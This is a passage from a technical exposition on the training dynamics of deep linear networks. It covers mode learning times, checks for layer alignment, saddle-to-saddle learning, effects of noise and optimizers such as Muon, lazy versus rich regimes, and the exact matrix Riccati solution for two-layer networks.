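τ du/dt = L u² (s − u),

and the time to go from u₀ to u is

t = (τ/L) [ (1/s²) ln( u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ) + 1/(s u₀) − 1/(s u) ],

which tends to zero as L grows. They warned that the result depends on treating training as continuous. Real gradient descent takes finite steps, and if a step is too large for the curvature of the loss, the weights overshoot and training becomes unstable. For an aligned mode the largest curvature occurs at the end of training and is proportional to L s^(2−2/L). The best learning rate therefore falls as 1/L.

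The number of steps is the training time divided by the learning rate, so for a mode of strength 1 it is proportional to L times the half-learning time. The last column of the table gives that product. It rises with depth and levels off at 1,005 in the limit of infinite depth, which is 145 times the value for two matrices. Saxe and colleagues emphasized that the delay caused by depth stays finite, but it can still be large. The delay is roughly proportional to s/u₀, so it is shorter when the mode starts out stronger. With u₀ = 0.1 the product is 2.2 for two matrices and 10.2 in the limit, a ratio of less than 5. Saxe and colleagues concluded that deep networks train fast only if their initial mode strengths are large, and that unsupervised pretraining is one way to achieve this.

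They tested both predictions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The networks had 3 to 100 layers of units (2 to 99 weight matrices), with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. All started aligned, with u₀ = 0.001. For each of fifteen depths, they tried twenty learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold in the fewest steps. Learning times levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell in inverse proportion to depth.

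This tested the aligned equations, because the authors had put the alignment in by hand. It shows that the step-size limit for a single mode carries over to a network with ten modes and real images, but not that a randomly initialized network would behave the same way. The authors acknowledged that the threshold was also far above the error that nonlinear networks reach on these images.

### Learning one mode at a time

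If modes of different strength rise at different times, the loss falls in steps, with one mode completed at each drop. Depth affects how clearly the steps separate. For data strengths 3 and 1 and u₀ = 0.001, when the strong mode reaches 90 percent of its strength, the weak mode has reached 2.9 percent of its own strength in a network with two matrices and 0.3 percent in a network with three.

Gissin and colleagues call the learning of two modes incremental if the stronger one nearly reaches its final value before the weaker one has moved much, and they asked how small u₀ must be for that to happen. Suppose the stronger mode must reach 90 percent of its final value before the weaker one reaches 10 percent of its own. For strengths of 1.5 and 1, the mode equation then implies that u₀ can be at most about 0.000008 with two matrices and 0.004 with three. For strengths of 1.1 and 1, the limits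 are about 4 × 10⁻²¹ and 0.00009. In general, the limit depends exponentially on the ratio of the strengths for two matrices and only polynomially for three or more. In practice, a two-matrix network therefore can't learn similar modes cleanly one at a time, but a deeper network can do so from realistic starting weights.

Their proof concerns a model in which each coordinate has one weight, raised to the power L. This model obeys the same equation as an aligned mode. They extended the proof to gradient descent with finite steps for two matrices, and the exponential requirement remained. They also found the two-matrix equation in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input, when the loss is the variance of the error instead of its mean square.

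The steps blur when there are many modes of similar strength. Martin and colleagues worked out what happens in a very wide two-matrix network that starts with W(2) at zero and W(1) small and pointing in random directions. Let ρ be the size of that start. A mode of strength s grows as ρe^(2st) when τ = 1, so by time t the network has learned the modes stronger than

ln(1/ρ) / 2t

and practically none of the weaker ones. With ρ = 10⁻⁶ the threshold is 0.69 at t = 10 and 0.35 at t = 20. Instead of dropping in steps, the loss falls smoothly as the threshold moves down through the strengths, and at each moment it is half the sum of the squared strengths still below the threshold. Stopping the training early therefore limits the rank of the network's matrix, much as a narrow hidden layer would. Early stopping in ordinary linear regression also favours strong directions, but there the cut is gradual.

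Martin and colleagues have an exact solution only for networks with two weight matrices. For deeper networks they use Saxe and colleagues' equation for aligned layers, and they describe the order in which alignment and growth happen in those networks as an open problem.

### The 1/s law in generative models

Researchers now use these learning times to predict which parts of a data set a generative model will learn late or miss. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The time needed to learn a direction in the data falls as a power of the variance along it. The model therefore learns the overall structure of an image orders of magnitude sooner than its fine detail, and stopping training early can leave visible errors in the detail. In experiments, deep fully connected networks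 learned in this order on both Gaussian data and natural images. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, instead quickly learned small patches first.

Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, apply the law to flow matching, in which a network learns the velocities that carry random starting points to points resembling the data. Their linear network has two weight matrices, and their data form clusters of unequal size. The inputs are not white, but the axes of their correlation matrix are the input directions of the modes. Saxe and colleagues had shown in 2013 that modes stay separate in that case too. If v is the average square of the input along a mode's direction, the equation becomes

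τ du/dt = 2u(s − vu).

The mode ends at s/v instead of s, and its early growth rate is still 2s.

Each cluster produces two modes. If the noise within clusters is small, the data strengths of both modes are proportional to the cluster's share of the data, w, so the time to learn the cluster is proportional to 1/w. One mode is about 4.5 times as strong as the other, so the network learns each cluster in two stages, and between them it carries the cluster's centre 79 percent of the way towards its target. With clusters containing 90, 9 and 1 percent of the data, the loss fell in steps. If training ends before the last of these steps, the model leaves out the smallest cluster, although it has the capacity to represent that cluster and would eventually learn it. Brandon and colleagues call this effective collapse.

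The 1/w law alone is not evidence that depth matters, because a one-layer network also learns low-variance directions late when its inputs are not white. Brandon and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 for linear networks with one weight matrix and with two, so the deeper network is distinguished by the staircase rather than the exponent.

Their nonlinear networks followed the law only roughly. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, the time to learn the smallest cluster grew as w^(−0.72) for shares w between 4 and 16 percent. On MNIST images of two digits, with the smaller class weighted between 10 and 50 percent, the exponent was −0.749. Reducing a cluster's share tenfold would make learning ten times slower under the linear theory, but only a little over five times slower at the measured exponents. Both ranges span only a factor of four or five, which is narrow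 for establishing a power law. The first network was also trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the gradient-flow equations do not strictly apply to it.

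## Checking whether the layers are aligned

The formulas for separate modes assume that the layers are aligned, but layers with random starting weights are not. Anyone with the weight matrices and the data can measure how far a network is from alignment. Networks that start with small weights often align early in training.

### Overlap between neighbouring layers

The output singular vectors of W(l) and the input singular vectors of W(l+1) are directions in the same hidden layer, so we can compare them directly. The first check computes the absolute value of the dot product between the strongest singular vectors from each side. This overlap is 1 if the two directions coincide. Unrelated directions typically have an overlap of about 0.03 in a layer of 1,000 units and 0.25 in a layer of 16 units, so an overlap of 0.25 is clear evidence of partial alignment in the wide layer but no evidence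 of it in the narrow one.

The same comparison works at the two ends of the network. The input singular vectors of W(1) should match the data's input directions q, and the output singular vectors of W(L) should match the output directions p.

Comparing individual singular vectors is unreliable when singular values are nearly equal. A matrix with 1 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has its singular vectors along the coordinate axes, but changing the two zeros to 0.01 turns them by 32 degrees. In such cases it is better to compare the top k vectors on each side as groups, by summing the squared dot products over all pairs and dividing by k. The result is 1 if the two groups span the same subspace and averages k/n for unrelated subspaces in a layer of n units. Martin and colleagues use an equivalent distance between subspaces to follow alignment during training.

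### The layer gap

The second check is the layer gap, W(l+1)^T W(l+1) − W(l)W(l)^T. It is stricter than the overlap because it is zero only if the two layers also have the same singular values.

The size of the gap means little without the size of the weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* therefore divides the norm of the gap (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the sum of the norms of its two terms. This ratio is 0 for balanced layers, 1 if one of the layers is zero, and about 0.5 for two large, square, independent Gaussian matrices of the same scale.

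The normalized gap can fall even when the layers come no closer to each other. In the same work, it fell during training in networks with two and four weight matrices that started from ordinary random weights. The unnormalized gap hardly changed, as the conservation law predicts for small steps, so the normalized gap fell mostly because the weights grew. Networks that started balanced stayed far closer to balance than the others ever came.

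### The network map in the data's modes

The third check uses the whole product W. The matrix P^T W Q has the mode strengths on its diagonal and the cross-mode terms elsewhere. We can summarize this matrix by its off-diagonal share, which is the norm of the off-diagonal part divided by the norm of the whole matrix.

The table gives all three measurements for the earlier example of two layers with singular values 3 and 1 and a rotation between them.

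| Angle between the layers | Overlap of top singular vectors | Normalized layer gap | Off-diagonal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |

The off-diagonal share is informative only during training. Once a network has fully learned the data, W = C, so its cross-mode terms are zero whatever its individual layers look like. At the start, the share is undefined if any layer's matrix is zero, because the product is then zero.

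*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* applied this check to 12-by-12 matrices learning modes of strength 1, 0.7 and 0.4, with small random starting weights and one fresh example per step. Most cross-mode terms stayed small for most of training. A few rose while the network was learning a mode. The largest was between the two strongest modes, because the second began to grow before the network had finished learning the first. Measuring cross-mode terms only before and after training would miss these peaks.

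### Why small weights align before the loss falls

Consider one mode of data strength s in a network with two weight matrices. Its vectors a and b start perpendicular to each other, with the same small length ε. As a + b grows and a − b shrinks early in training, the cosine of the angle between a and b rises as

tanh(2st/τ),

and the mode strength is ε² sinh(2st/τ). With s = 1, τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the cosine reaches 0.96 at t = 1 and 0.999 at t = 2. At that point the mode strength is still only 0.00003, and it reaches half its data strength at t = 7.3. Starting ten times smaller delays the half-learning time by 2.3 but does not change the cosine, because ε cancels out of it.

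Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, use the term silent alignment for layers aligning before the loss falls. They analysed two-matrix networks with one output, whitened inputs and random starting weights of scale σ. The layers align in a time of order 1/s, regardless of σ, while the loss falls at a time of about (1/s) ln(s/σ²), which is later when σ is small. The paper also reports the effect in ReLU networks trained on whitened images.

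Two separate mechanisms align the network. First, early growth amplifies only the part of W(1) that responds to the mode's input direction, so this part soon dominates the random remainder and the input end aligns with the data. Second, the conservation law keeps the layer gap at its initial size, of order σ², while the learned singular values grow to about √s in each layer. Once the network has learned something, the gap is negligible in comparison, so the two layers have nearly the same singular vectors in the hidden layer.

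With several modes, a strong mode may start to reduce the loss before a weak one has aligned. For all modes to align first, Atanasov and colleagues require the slowest alignment time, 1/s_min, to be much shorter than the earliest learning time, which amounts to

ln(s_max/u₀) ≫ s_max/s_min.

If the strongest mode has strength 3 and the starting strength u₀ is 10⁻⁶, the left side is 15. The condition holds fairly well if the weakest mode has strength 1, but fails if it has strength 0.15. The weakest mode can still align later, during the plateau in the loss before that mode is learned, so the overlaps should be measured mode by mode.

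Martin and colleagues calculated that, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, the squared distance between the network's top k singular directions and those of the data shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t), with τ = 1. For strengths 3 and 1, this factor is 0.0003 at t = 2. For strengths 1.1 and 1, it doesn't fall to 0.01 until t = 23. A network that starts at u₀ = 10⁻⁶ learns both of those modes long before then, so their individual directions may still be mixed when it has learned them. If the network and the number of modes are both very large and the data strengths form a continuum, there is no gap between s_k and s_(k+1), and the guaranteed rate drops to 1/t.

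The timing of alignment depends on the network's depth. In a network with L matrices of scale σ, each matrix changes at a rate of order σ^(L−1), or σ^(L−2) relative to its own size. This relative rate does not depend on σ for two matrices, but for three or more it falls as σ shrinks, so alignment slows down along with learning. Atanasov and colleagues found that the alignment and learning times both grow as σ^(−(L−2)), so starting from smaller weights no longer separates the two phases. In their simulations of a three-matrix network with 30 inputs and 50 units in each hidden layer, alignment still came first at every starting scale, but they have no proof that it must.

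Layers can also align by the end of training when the initial weights are not small. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied classification problems in which a linear boundary separates the classes, with losses that keep decreasing as the outputs grow, such as the logistic loss. They proved that each matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a matrix of rank one, and that the overlap between neighbouring layers tends to 1. The conservation law helps explain this result, because the layer gap stays constant while the weights grow without limit, so the gap becomes negligible relative to the weights. With squared error, the weights stop growing once the network fits the data, so large starting gaps do not disappear in this way.

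### From saddle to saddle

After the silent phase, a network with small starting weights learns its modes in stages. For data strengths 3, 2 and 1 and a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, the sigmoid solution for two matrices predicts that the modes reach half their final strength at times 2.5, 3.6 and 6.9. The loss starts at 7 and drops to 2.5, then 0.5, then 0 as each mode is learned.

At each intermediate level the network is close to a saddle point. The gradient nearly vanishes there because the weights for the unlearned modes are too small to pass on the remaining error. The next mode still grows exponentially. Martin and colleagues show that the network stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the size of the initial weights, and then moves to the next saddle in a time of order one. Starting with smaller weights therefore lengthens the plateaus without slowing the drops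 between them.

The loss curve alone does not show whether a network has stopped learning or is temporarily stuck near a saddle. The number of singular values of W well above zero is more informative, because it rises by one at each drop in the loss if the modes have distinct strengths. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* reports this pattern in a network with six weight matrices, which learned the five modes of its target from strongest to weakest.

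Late learning can also be a sign of imperfect alignment. Modes in an aligned network do not compete, so a mode learned later than the sigmoid predicts was probably delayed by interference. Saxe and colleagues expressed this delay in their simulations as a fraction of the predicted half-learning time, and still considered the aligned solutions "excellent approximations" for small random initial weights. In the earlier example with two hidden units, competition delayed the weak mode by 67 percent. This check is less direct than the others because the predicted time depends on the assumed starting strength.

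### Large starts and finite steps

If the starting weights are large, the silent phase disappears. With σ² close to s, the logarithm in the learning time is near zero, so the loss begins to fall before the directions have settled. The layer gap also stays at roughly σ²/s relative to what the network learns. For s = 1, this ratio is 10⁻⁴ at σ = 0.01 and of order one at σ = 1. A network with large starting weights can therefore fit the data perfectly while the overlaps between its layers stay well below 1. A loss that falls from the first steps, together with a normalized gap that remains large, is a sign of this.

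Finite steps have a weaker effect. For a network with one weight per layer, one step of size η multiplies the gap b² − a² by exactly

1 − η²(s − ab)²,

so gradient descent with small steps slowly balances the layers. In the earlier example with a = 0.1, b = 1 and s = 3, the gap of 0.99 shrinks by only about 2 percent over the whole of training if η = 0.01. A gap that changes much more than this points to a larger step size or another influence, such as weight decay.

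### Minibatch noise

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. How this affects alignment depends strongly on whether the labels are noisy.

Without label noise, SGD noise vanishes as the network approaches a solution, because a solution fits every example exactly. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* found that SGD noise slows the learning of the modes but doesn't change their order. For aligned and balanced layers, it predicts that the noise along a mode peaks partway through learning, when the mode's learned strength reaches a certain fraction of its strength in the data. That fraction is half for two matrices and 60 percent for four.

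With label noise the fluctuations continue after training has converged. For a balanced, aligned mode of strength s, the same analysis gives a variance of

ηLν s^(2−2/L) / 2B,

where ν is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. With η = 0.005, ν = 0.1, B = 1, s = 1 and two matrices, the mode strength varies by about 2 percent. Cross-mode terms of similar size are probably noise too, and averaging the weights over many steps reduces them.

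Over a long time, label noise can also change the layers systematically. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a linear residual network on examples whose target output is the input plus random noise. A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, so layer l acts as the effective matrix I + W(l). With two layers, the network is optimal whenever the second effective matrix is the inverse of the first. Gradient flow would stop at the first of these solutions it reached, but stochastic gradient descent kept moving among them.

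The drift comes from the combination of finite steps and noisy gradients. To leading order, it resembles gradient flow on a modified loss, which adds η/4 times the average squared norm of the minibatch gradient. In the two-layer network this penalty separates into one term per output direction. If the label noise in a direction has variance ν and the first effective matrix has singular value a there, the term is proportional to

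a² + ν/a².

The minimum is at a = ν^(1/4). The last effective matrix must undo the first, so its singular value is ν^(−1/4). If the noise variance is 16 times as large in one direction as in another, the first layer's singular value is twice as large there and the last layer's is half as large.

In simulations with 16 inputs, the learned singular values followed this fourth-root law closely. In a three-layer network, the middle layer had equal singular values, and only the first and last layers depended on the noise. Arditi and colleagues derived the same pattern for any depth, but they did not prove that training converges to these solutions. The predictions were less accurate when the input correlations and the noise had different principal directions.

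In these solutions, the two effective layers share their singular vectors in the hidden layer, so they are aligned. But the direction that the first layer stretches most is the one that the last layer stretches least, so the overlap between the two top singular vectors is zero. The overlaps between all pairs of singular vectors are therefore a better test of alignment than the overlap between the top two. In aligned layers with distinct singular values, each singular vector of one layer has an overlap of 1 with exactly one singular vector of the other. These solutions also have a nonzero layer gap unless the noise is equally strong in every direction, even if the layers started balanced.

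The long-term effect takes many steps to appear. Arditi and colleagues trained the three-layer network for 1.5 million steps with noisy labels throughout, so there is little reason to expect the effect in a short run with clean labels.

### Weight decay and correlated inputs

Weight decay improves balance, but often too late to help with predicting when the network learns. With a decay strength of λ = 0.01 and τ = 1 the layer gap halves every 35 units of time, whereas a mode of strength 1 that starts at 10⁻⁶ is half learned after 7. Weight decay also changes where the modes end up. In a balanced two-matrix network each mode follows

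τ du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u),

so it stops at s − λ, and modes weaker than λ die out. If every mode falls short of its data strength by the same amount while the cross-mode terms are zero, weight decay is the likely cause and the layers may be perfectly aligned.

In the residual networks of Arditi and colleagues, weight decay pulled the effective layers towards the identity instead of towards zero. The singular values moved closer to 1 but kept part of their dependence on the noise.

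Inputs that are correlated or have unequal variances are a more serious problem, because they make the network align with the wrong directions first. While the weights are small, the error is almost equal to C, so the layers align with the modes of C. At the end of training, W must equal CR⁻¹, where R is the input correlation matrix, and its singular directions are generally different. Suppose a network's single output should depend equally on two uncorrelated inputs, one with four times the variance of the other. The input direction that W(1) learns first is 31 degrees away from the final one. Atanasov and colleagues show that the layer has to turn while the loss is falling, so alignment is no longer silent. The overlap between W(1) and the input direction of C rises early and then declines, even though the network is learning correctly.

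Even when the inputs are correlated, the modes stay separate if the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the input directions of the modes. We can test for this before training. Saxe and colleagues suggest computing Q^T R Q and checking whether it is approximately diagonal. They found that it is for the MNIST digits.

Unsupervised pretraining produces an aligned start only under the same condition. Each layer first learns to reproduce the output of the layer below it, which aligns the network with the principal axes of the inputs. If these axes match the modes, training on the actual task begins with aligned layers and mode strengths near 1. On MNIST, a pretrained linear network with four weight matrices learned faster than one with small random weights, even counting the pretraining time.

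### Optimizers that even out the modes

Gradient flow conserves the layer gap, but other optimizers follow different rules. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) compares several optimizers for aligned, balanced layers by splitting a mode's growth rate into two factors. The first is L u^(1−1/L), which is the same for every optimizer, and the second is the rate at which the optimizer changes each layer's singular value. For gradient flow, this second factor is u^(1−1/L)(s − u)/τ, which is tiny for weak modes.

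Muon's updates have the same size in every singular direction, so all aligned modes grow at the same rate in each layer until they reach their targets, and the weakest modes reach theirs first. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied this for two weight matrices, without momentum, in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Training with Muon does not slow down near saddle points. With a fixed step size, the singular values eventually oscillate around their targets, so the step size has to shrink for training to converge.

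Muon also aligns the layers when training starts from small random weights, and smaller starting weights lead to earlier alignment. All its updates have the same size, so a small matrix changes direction within a few steps. Steps that are too large for the starting weights can prevent alignment. For example, if a two-layer network has one weight per layer, starting at −0.1 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.2, both weights change sign at every step and the network never learns.

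After alignment, Muon conserves the difference between the layers' singular values instead of the difference between their squares. In the earlier network with a = 0.1, b = 1 and s = 3, gradient flow ends with weights of 1.60 and 1.88, and the layer gap stays at 0.99. Muon keeps the difference between the weights at 0.9, so they end at 1.34 and 2.24 and the gap grows to 3.2. A growing gap therefore doesn't mean that training with Muon has gone wrong. Rhee and colleagues find that Muon also ends with nearly balanced layers if the starting weights are small enough. Their account rests on calculations for simple cases and on simulations, not a general proof.

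Minibatch noise partly restores the order in which gradient flow learns the modes. *From Parallel to Sequential* analyzes aligned modes under a simplified Muon without momentum, where each mode's update depends only on the sign of its remaining error. Adding random noise much larger than the error before taking the sign makes the sign nearly random, with a slight bias proportional to the error, so on average the mode again grows in proportion to its remaining error. The table compares the half-learning times of modes with data strengths 3 and 1 in a two-matrix network.

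| Training method | Growth of the mode strength u | Time for strength 3, relative to strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, starting at 10⁻⁶ | proportional to u(s − u) | 0.36 |
| Muon on the full data, starting near zero | proportional to √u until u = s | 1.73 |
| Muon with strong minibatch noise, starting near zero | proportional to √u (s − u) | 0.58 |

The noise reverses the order in which Muon learns the modes, but the stages are less distinct than under gradient flow. In simulations of low-rank matrix reconstruction, small batches separated the modes more clearly than this equation predicts. *From Parallel to Sequential* suggests that this is because real minibatch noise has a low-rank structure that the equation leaves out. It also reports that smaller batches led to representations of lower effective rank in vision transformers and language models. This result fits the same explanation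 but does not show that the layers of those networks were aligned.

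## Solving the equations when the layers are not aligned or not balanced

The sigmoid formulas assume aligned layers and modes that start with the same strength in every layer. A difference in initial weight size between the layers can shorten or remove the plateau. For networks with two weight matrices, the equations still have exact solutions in many such cases. For deeper networks with random weights, the most complete theory describes averages over the hidden units, and researchers solve its equations numerically.

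### One mode with unequal layers

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, a and b, and learns a single mode of data strength 1 with τ = 1. If both weights start at 0.0316, their product is 0.001 and the mode reaches half its strength at t = 3.45. If they start at a = 0.001 and b = 1, the product is the same, so the network initially computes the same function, but the mode reaches half its strength at t = 0.60.

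The conservation law explains the difference. In this network the layer gap is δ = b² − a², which stays constant. The mode strength u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ, and

(a² + b²)² = (b² − a²)² + 4a²b² = δ² + 4u²,

so the equation for u is

τ du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²) (s − u).

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, derived this equation for a single hidden unit with any number of inputs and solved it exactly. With δ = 0 it reduces to the balanced equation, whose factor 2u is tiny at the start. With a gap, the factor is never less than |δ|, however small u is. In the example it starts at 1 instead of 0.002, so the unbalanced network begins to learn 500 times as fast. Integrating the equation gives

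t = (τ/c) [arsinh z(u) − arsinh z(u₀)], where z(u) = (δ² + 4su) / (2|δ|(s − u)) and c = √(δ² + 4s²).

The function arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. In the example, c is 2.24 and z rises from 0.50 to 3, which gives the time of 0.60.

A small gap also limits how long the plateau lasts. If |δ| is much smaller than s and the product starts at zero, the half-learning time is about (τ/2s) ln(4s/|δ|), the same as for a balanced network that starts at u₀ = |δ|/4. With δ = 0.01 and s = 1, this time is 3.0τ, so making the initial product smaller can't delay learning the mode beyond that. The table shows the effect of larger gaps for u₀ = 0.001.

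| Layer gap δ | Half-learning time, s = 3 | Half-learning time, s = 1 | Weight b at start and end, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.03 and 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.81 | 0.32 and 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.00 and 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 3.16 and 3.18 |

The gap speeds up the weak mode more than the strong one. At δ = 10 the network learns both modes in almost the same time, whereas a balanced network learns the strong mode first.

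With more layers, the length of the plateau depends on how many of them start small, because each layer changes at a rate proportional to the product of the others. The initial product alone therefore poorly predicts when a mode will appear. For example, with three weight matrices, s = 1 and a starting product of 0.001, the half-learning time is 9.14 if all three weights start at 0.1. It falls to 3.21, slightly less than for a balanced network with two matrices, if two start at 0.0316 and one at 1, and to 0.53 if one starts at 0.001 and the others at 1.

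The gap also matters when the task changes. Suppose a network has learned a mode of strength 1 and the data then change so that the correct strength is −1. The strength must pass through zero, where the factor √(δ² + 4u²) equals |δ|. A balanced network has δ = 0, so it stops there. A network with δ = 1 reaches −0.5, half the new target, after 1.12τ, and one with δ = 0.01 takes 5.6τ. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with many hidden units too, balanced networks fail at this reversal and networks with a nonzero gap of the kind it studies succeed. In simulations, rounding errors eventually push balanced networks past the saddle point, but very slowly.

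### Rich and lazy training

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the network's output for another. In the one-mode network it is a² + b², the factor that sets the learning speed. At δ = 10 this factor grows only from 10 to 10.2 during training, so the network learns almost exactly like a one-layer model, with u ≈ s(1 − e^(−|δ|t/τ)). Researchers call this lazy training. At δ = 0 the factor grows from 0.002 to 2 and the learning curve is a sigmoid, which researchers call rich training or feature learning.

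In lazy training, the hidden representation hardly changes if the first layer is the large one, but it can change a lot if the second layer is, so the common description of lazy training as leaving the representation nearly unchanged does not always hold. In the last row of the table, where the second layer is large, the first-layer weight grows a thousandfold, from 0.0003 to 0.31, yet it is still too small next to b to affect the kernel. Dominé and colleagues found that in networks with many modes, the large layer ends up close to a multiple of a matrix with perpendicular columns or rows, which carries no information about the task, while the small layer takes on the structure of the task. They call this the semi-structured lazy regime.

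One experiment measured how the balance between layers affects transfer. The networks first learned the features of a set of living things that form a hierarchy. Each network then learned a new feature for one item, with most of its weights frozen, and was tested on whether it extended that feature sensibly to related items. Balanced networks did, and networks with larger weights in the second layer did so even better. Networks with larger weights in the first layer did not generalize, because their hidden layer had not learned the hierarchy.

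Large weights can also make training lazy when both layers are the same size. Suppose a mode has two hidden units, and its vectors a and b both have length R and are perpendicular. The initial output is zero. Following the flow equations, the learning speed is

√(4R⁴ + 4u²),

which is the earlier expression with 2R² in place of δ. With R = 10 and s = 1, the vectors need to turn by only about 0.3 degrees each to fit the data. With R = 0.1 they must become nearly parallel. The two layers have equal norms, but the gap matrix bb^T − aa^T is not zero and has eigenvalues R² and −R². In this example, too, what keeps the training lazy is a large layer gap.

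The relative size of the two layers' weights matters most when the hidden layer is narrow. Kunin and colleagues call an initialization upstream if the second layer's weights are larger, which makes the first layer learn faster, and downstream in the opposite case. An example is a network with two inputs, one hidden unit, one output and a target of strength 1. Its first-layer weights form a vector w, and its second layer is a single weight a.

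In an upstream start with a = 10 and w tiny, w turns towards the target almost immediately. The error falls as e^(−100t/τ), so less than 1 percent of it remains by t = 0.05τ. In a downstream start, w has length 10 and points 60 degrees away from the target, and a is zero. The second layer quickly reaches the best value for that direction, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.375. The loss can then fall further only as w turns, at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖. This ratio is about 0.005 at this point, and the cosine of the angle between w and the target takes about 127τ to rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

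Dominé and colleagues describe the same pattern in wider networks as delayed rich training. It occurs when the large layer cannot express the solution from its initial weights. This happens in networks with more inputs than outputs when the first layer is larger, and in networks with more outputs than inputs when the second layer is larger. During the first phase alone, such a network would appear to be lazy and to have finished learning.

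Giving the layers different learning rates has a similar effect. If the first layer has learning rate η₁ and the second η₂, the conserved quantity in Kunin and colleagues' model is η₁a² − η₂‖w‖². A network whose weights are the same size in both layers can therefore behave like an unbalanced one. Kunin and colleagues also conclude that rapid rich learning happens only from balanced starts in linear networks, whereas an upstream start can accelerate it in some nonlinear networks.

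### The matrix Riccati solution

When there are several modes and the layers are not aligned, the modes compete for hidden units and no longer have separate equations. Networks with two weight matrices still have an exact solution, which Fukumizu (1998) found in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues generalized it to networks that start with knowledge from earlier training.

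The method tracks products of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Stacking the transpose of W(1) on top of W(2) gives a matrix V, with a row for every input and output and a column for every hidden unit. The matrix M = VV^T has four blocks. (The papers write it as QQ^T, but Q already stands for the input directions here.) The lower left block is W(2)W(1), the map the network computes, and the upper right block is its transpose. The upper left block, W(1)^T W(1), describes how similar the hidden responses to different inputs are. The lower right block, W(2)W(2)^T, describes how similar the weights into different outputs are. With whitened inputs, the two diagonal blocks also determine the tangent kernel.

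Written out for the two parts of V, the flow equations are

τ dW(1)^T/dt = C^T W(2) − W(1)^T [W(2)^T W(2)]

τ dW(2)/dt = C W(1)^T − W(2) [W(1)W(1)^T].

The matrices in square brackets are different, which prevents us from combining the two equations. Dominé and colleagues therefore assume that the layers are λ-balanced, meaning that the layer gap is a multiple of the identity:

W(2)^T W(2) − W(1)W(1)^T = λI.

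By the conservation law this remains true throughout training. Each bracket is then half of their sum, V^T V, plus or minus λI/2, and the two equations merge into

τ dV/dt = FV − ½ V V^T V.

F is a fixed matrix with C in its lower left block, C^T in its upper right block, and −λI/2 and λI/2 on its diagonal. Multiplying by V^T and adding the transpose gives

τ dM/dt = FM + MF − M².

This is a matrix Riccati equation, the matrix version of the equation behind the sigmoid. Its linear terms make M grow, and the quadratic term stops the growth. The solution from a starting matrix V₀ is

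M(t) = e^(Ft/τ) V₀ A(t)⁻¹ V₀^T e^(Ft/τ)

A(t) = I + V₀^T [(e^(2Ft/τ) − I) / 2F] V₀,

where the expression in brackets means that each eigenvalue f of F is replaced by (e^(2ft/τ) − 1)/2f.

A mode of data strength s gives F the eigenvalues ±√(s² + λ²/4), and the positive one is the mode's growth rate. When the layers are balanced (λ = 0), modes of strength 3 and 1 grow at rates 3 and 1. When λ = 10, the rates are 5.8 and 5.1, which are nearly the same, so training is lazy. If the layers are also aligned, each mode separately follows the one-mode equation with δ = λ, and the earlier table applies to it.

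The competition between modes comes from the inverse of A(t), a matrix with one row and column per hidden unit. If λ is zero and each mode starts with aᵢ = bᵢ, then

A(t) = I + Σ [(e^(2sᵢt/τ) − 1)/sᵢ] aᵢaᵢ^T, and uᵢ = e^(2sᵢt/τ) aᵢ^T A(t)⁻¹ aᵢ.

If the vectors aᵢ are perpendicular, the inverse acts on each mode separately and the formula reduces to the sigmoid. If they overlap, a strong mode makes A(t) very large along its own hidden direction, and the inverse then nearly cancels the other modes' components along that direction.

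In the earlier example with two hidden units, mode 1 has strength 3 and starts at (1.7, 0), and mode 2 has strength 1 and starts at (0.3, 0.2). At t = 1.59τ the diagonal entries of A are about 13,400 for the first hidden unit and 1.92 for the second. Mode 2's first component contributes a negligible 0.09/13,400, and its second contributes 0.04/1.92. Multiplying their sum by e^(2t/τ) = 24 gives a mode strength of 0.50. The formula reproduces the delayed half-learning time and shows why the later part of the curve depends only on the second component.

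In its general form the inverse also mixes the four blocks of M, which makes the solution hard to interpret. Dominé and colleagues worked out the eigenvectors of F and obtained a separate formula for each block. The formula also divides one exponentially large number by another, which causes numerical problems. They avoid these by rearranging the formula so that only decaying exponentials remain. The rearrangement requires a certain matrix built from the starting weights to be invertible, which also guarantees that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

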